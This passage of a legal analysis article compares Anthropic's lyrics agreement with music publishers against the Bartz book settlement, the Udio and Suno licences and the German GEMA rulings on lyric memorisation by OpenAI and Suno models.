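Anthropic told Fortune that Sony and Warner's lawyers were "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts", and cited *Bartz* for its position that training is fair use. "Recycling" is a fair description, because the torrenting figures come from *Bartz* and Oppenheim + Zebrak represents the plaintiffs in this suit and in both of the publishers' cases. But the overlap is a weak defence, since Sony and Warner own different rights and could not recover for their songs through someone else's lawsuit.

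In December 2025, Anthropic warned that the firm could use the disputed song list to find new clients and songs. The firm filed the Sony and Warner suit eight months later, but there is no public evidence that it used the list to do so.

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Works | Main claims | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord and ABKCO (first case) | 18 October 2023 | 499 | Training, Claude's answers, copyright management information | Argued in October; no ruling known |
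| Universal, Concord and ABKCO (second case) | 28 January 2026 | 20,517, including 714 listed for torrenting | Torrenting, training, Claude's answers, copyright management information | Claims dismissed on 4 November, with permission to amend |
| BMG | March 2026 | 493 | Training, Claude's answers, copyright management information; also alleges torrenting | Hearing on partial dismissal set for 24 February 2027 |
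| Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell | 28 August 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | Torrenting, training, Claude's answers, copyright management information | Pending; no ruling known |

The list of songs in BMG's suit overlaps with the lists in both of the publishers' cases, and Anthropic has suggested that the companies may disagree about who owns what. Anthropic has an interest in not paying two of them in full for the same infringement, so in April Judge Lee told the parties to discuss how and when to resolve such disputes. She also asked whether she could rule on fair use in the first case before they were resolved.

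Smaller companies have sued too. Round Hill Music filed a case on 17 August, and eight days later Anthropic asked Judge Lee, in its *Admin. Mot. to Consider if Cases Should Be Related* (2026), to treat it as related to the three already before her. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reported another suit, by a music holdings company, that also alleges piracy and the removal of copyright information. If these cases are assigned to Judge Lee, her ruling on the 499 songs will strongly indicate how she would decide the others, though BMG, Sony, Warner and Round Hill are not parties to the first case and could argue the question themselves.

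## How does the agreement compare with other AI copyright deals?

The agreement gave the publishers less than other rights holders have obtained from AI companies, except that it included an enforceable promise about Claude's answers. The book authors who settled with Anthropic for $1.5 billion got no such promise. The publishers received no money, no licence and no finding of wrongdoing by Anthropic.

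| | Money | Licence | Deletion | Control of outputs | Finding of liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics agreement | None | None | None | Anthropic must maintain its guardrails | None |
| *Bartz* settlement | $1.5 billion | None | Pirated files and copies of them | None | None |
| Udio and Suno settlements | Undisclosed | Yes | Suno to retire its older models | Limits on downloads | None |
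| *GEMA v. OpenAI* ruling | Damages, amount not yet set | None | No separate order | Ban on reproducing nine lyrics | Yes, under appeal |

### The $1.5 billion settlement with book authors

When *Bartz v. Anthropic* settled, Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated books. The parties signed binding terms on 25 August 2025, about three months before the trial date. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who took over the case from Judge Alsup, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the fund provides about $3,000 for each of 482,460 listed works, before legal fees and costs. That is four times the statutory minimum of $750 but 2% of the maximum.

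Anthropic paid so much because the case involved so many works. At the maximum award, the listed works alone would have cost it about $72 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported that the company had complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle a case that might have cost it as much as $1 trillion. The music publishers had far less leverage in December 2024, when their case covered 500 songs and they did not yet know about the pirated books.

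At $3,000 per work, the publishers would receive about $2.1 million for the 714 works listed in their torrenting claim, or about $62 million for all 20,517 works in the second case. The smaller sum is the fairer comparison because the authors had already lost their claim over training when they settled. The publishers have not lost theirs, so they have reason to ask for more.

Many authors got nothing from the book settlement because a book qualified only if it had a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic downloaded about seven million pirated copies. The list of qualifying books is only about 7% as long, though some of those copies were presumably duplicates. Music publishers don't have to meet this registration requirement to complain under the lyrics agreement.

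Owners claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91.3%. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an estimate by the novelist Courtney Milan that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed work, which the author and publisher often split equally. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date of the first payments, which would cover about 70% of each award.

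Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reported that two law firms were appealing their exclusion from the attorney fees. A class member also filed a notice of appeal, partly because the settlement left out unregistered books.

### Inputs in one deal, outputs in the other

The authors gave up their claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied their books, but only for conduct before 25 August 2025 and only, in Alsup's words, "up to the point of any AI output". They kept every claim about what Claude produces, so a novelist who has accepted a settlement payment can still sue if Claude reproduces a chapter of her novel. But their settlement gives them no complaints procedure and no promise that Anthropic will maintain its filters. The lyrics agreement instead regulates Claude's answers and leaves all claims about inputs open.

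The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, unless it must preserve them for other lawsuits, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) that the authors and Anthropic filed in January. The publishers' second case concerns the same downloads, so Anthropic may have to keep some of the files until that case ends.

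Anthropic also had to state that no part of either collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. If that is correct, Claude did not learn lyrics from the songbooks in those collections. The publishers could still win damages for the downloads, but they would find it harder to use the piracy against Anthropic's fair use defence for training.

Anthropic did not have to delete or retrain Claude under either deal. Tod Cohen, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told Bloomberg Government that the *Bartz* terms seemed "like a win for Anthropic" for that reason. Neither deal sets a precedent on training, a point The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* made about *Bartz*. Other judges can still consider Alsup's earlier fair use ruling.

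### Licences from Udio and Suno

Unlike either of Anthropic's deals, the record companies' settlements with AI music generators licensed future use. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The companies did not disclose the payments. In August 2026, Music Business Worldwide reported that Warner was still the only major record company to have settled with Suno. Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony was suing both Suno and Udio.

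The settlements limited what users could do with the songs they generated. Udio stopped allowing downloads and kept the songs inside its own service, which Universal and Udio called a "walled garden". Suno kept downloads but said it would restrict them to paying customers, with monthly caps, and replace its existing models with licensed ones.

These limits mainly control where users can distribute AI songs, whereas Anthropic's guardrails control which words Claude can produce. This difference affects market dilution because a song that can't leave Udio can't take a share of Spotify's royalties, even if it copies nobody. The lyrics agreement doesn't restrict new lyrics, which users can paste into any music generator.

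The publishers would probably find it harder to get a similar licence from Anthropic. Suno and Udio sell music, so a catalogue of songs is central to their business. Anthropic sells a general-purpose model and says lyrics are a tiny fraction of the text it needs.

### A German ruling on lyrics

The closest factual comparison is a court judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025.

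GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants based on GPT-4o, which they had instructed to act as lyrics experts. Without searching the web, ChatGPT reproduced recognisable parts of all nine lyrics, sometimes mixed with invented lines.

LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) treats these answers as proof of memorisation. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the judges thought the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. They held that a memorised lyric is a copy even if it exists only as probabilities spread across a model's parameters. They compared such a lyric to an MP3 file, which discards much of the original recording but still counts as a copy of the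 song.

German law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court held that this exception can cover copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not a lyric that remains in the finished model. Training that leaves no memorised lyric in the model might still fall within the exception, unless the copyright owner had validly opted out.

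The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because it had designed the models, chosen their training data and trained them. A user can take over that responsibility by provoking a particular answer. To show how, OpenAI submitted a puzzle of 13 small tasks, including naming the German goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this had little in common with asking for the words of a song.

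That reasoning would defeat Anthropic's argument that the user makes the copy, at least for simple requests. Judge Lee must apply American law and does not have to follow the ruling. The ruling may also protect shorter excerpts than some filters block, since the judges found that 15 words from "Männer" were enough for protection.

OpenAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the German court's ban. It must also disclose how often it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court has not yet calculated. Anthropic's agreement contains no comparable list of remedies. But the German order covers nine lyrics, while the agreement covers the publishers' whole catalogues.

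The Munich ruling is not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case tracker by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

German legal scholars disagree about the court's view of memorisation. In lecture slides, Förster (2026) cites one scholar who finds it convincing at its core. The slides also cite Alexander Peukert, who objects that parameters do not represent any particular work and that an answer is not fixed until the model generates it. The Munich judges decided not to refer the matter to the European Court of Justice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there that should clarify the same questions.

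### The training ban that GEMA won

GEMA later won a ban on training, which Judge Lee had refused to grant the music publishers. On 31 July 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno not to copy five songs and the chorus of a sixth to train its music models in the United States. The order also bars Suno from storing the songs in a model in Germany, offering that model to the German public and producing altered versions of the songs. This judgment is not final either.

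GEMA had attached the six works to its claim, so the court could define the ban precisely, whereas the music publishers had asked Judge Lee to protect an unknown number of songs.

GEMA also disclosed that its staff and lawyers had entered identical requests 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5", supplying the original lyrics and a musical style each time. GEMA then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. The figures don't show how many attempts failed, but they give some idea of the effort behind the examples. The American publishers resisted disclosing similar information about their tests of Claude.

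The two German cases also show a limit of guardrails. In the Suno case, GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards addressed only the model's output, not what the model had memorised. If a memorised lyric is itself an illegal copy, as the court held in the OpenAI case, even a perfect output filter would leave the original infringement in place. An American court has yet to decide whether to treat Claude's parameters the same way.

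### A workable model or a truce?

The agreement was quick and cheap compared with the *Bartz* settlement. The publishers and Anthropic signed it five weeks after their hearing, and Judge Lee approved it three days later. In *Bartz*, final approval came almost 11 months after the parties signed the terms, partly because the administrator had to send notices to nearly 600,000 potential class members. The administrator's estimated expenses alone were about $15 million.

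There is a good case for using the agreement as a template. It shows that a court can supervise controls on a chatbot's answers without listing millions of songs or designing the filters itself. It also allows for filters failing. The LG München I judges noted that researchers had found no complete way to prevent a model from reproducing its training data, so a developer that promised never to output a lyric would probably break its promise. A duty to maintain the filters and respond to complaints is easier to meet.

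A duty that a company can easily meet may not protect rights holders much. No complaint or failure rate has been made public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure has improved Claude's guardrails. Another publisher using the agreement as a model would benefit from asking for regular tests and a fixed deadline for replies.

The agreement left open whether Anthropic must pay to train on lyrics, so it can be seen less favourably as a truce, as Barcott called it. But it did little to delay an answer to that question. Judge Lee ruled on the publishers' request for a training ban less than three months later, and the parties spent most of the next year and a half gathering evidence and preparing their arguments on fair use.

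The larger drawback for the publishers is that the agreement earns them nothing when people ask Claude for lyrics. When Claude refuses a request, the user may give up or go to a licensed website, which protects the publishers' existing income. Under a licence, Claude could supply the lyrics and Anthropic would pay the publishers, but Anthropic has little reason to buy one if it can satisfy the court by having Claude refuse.
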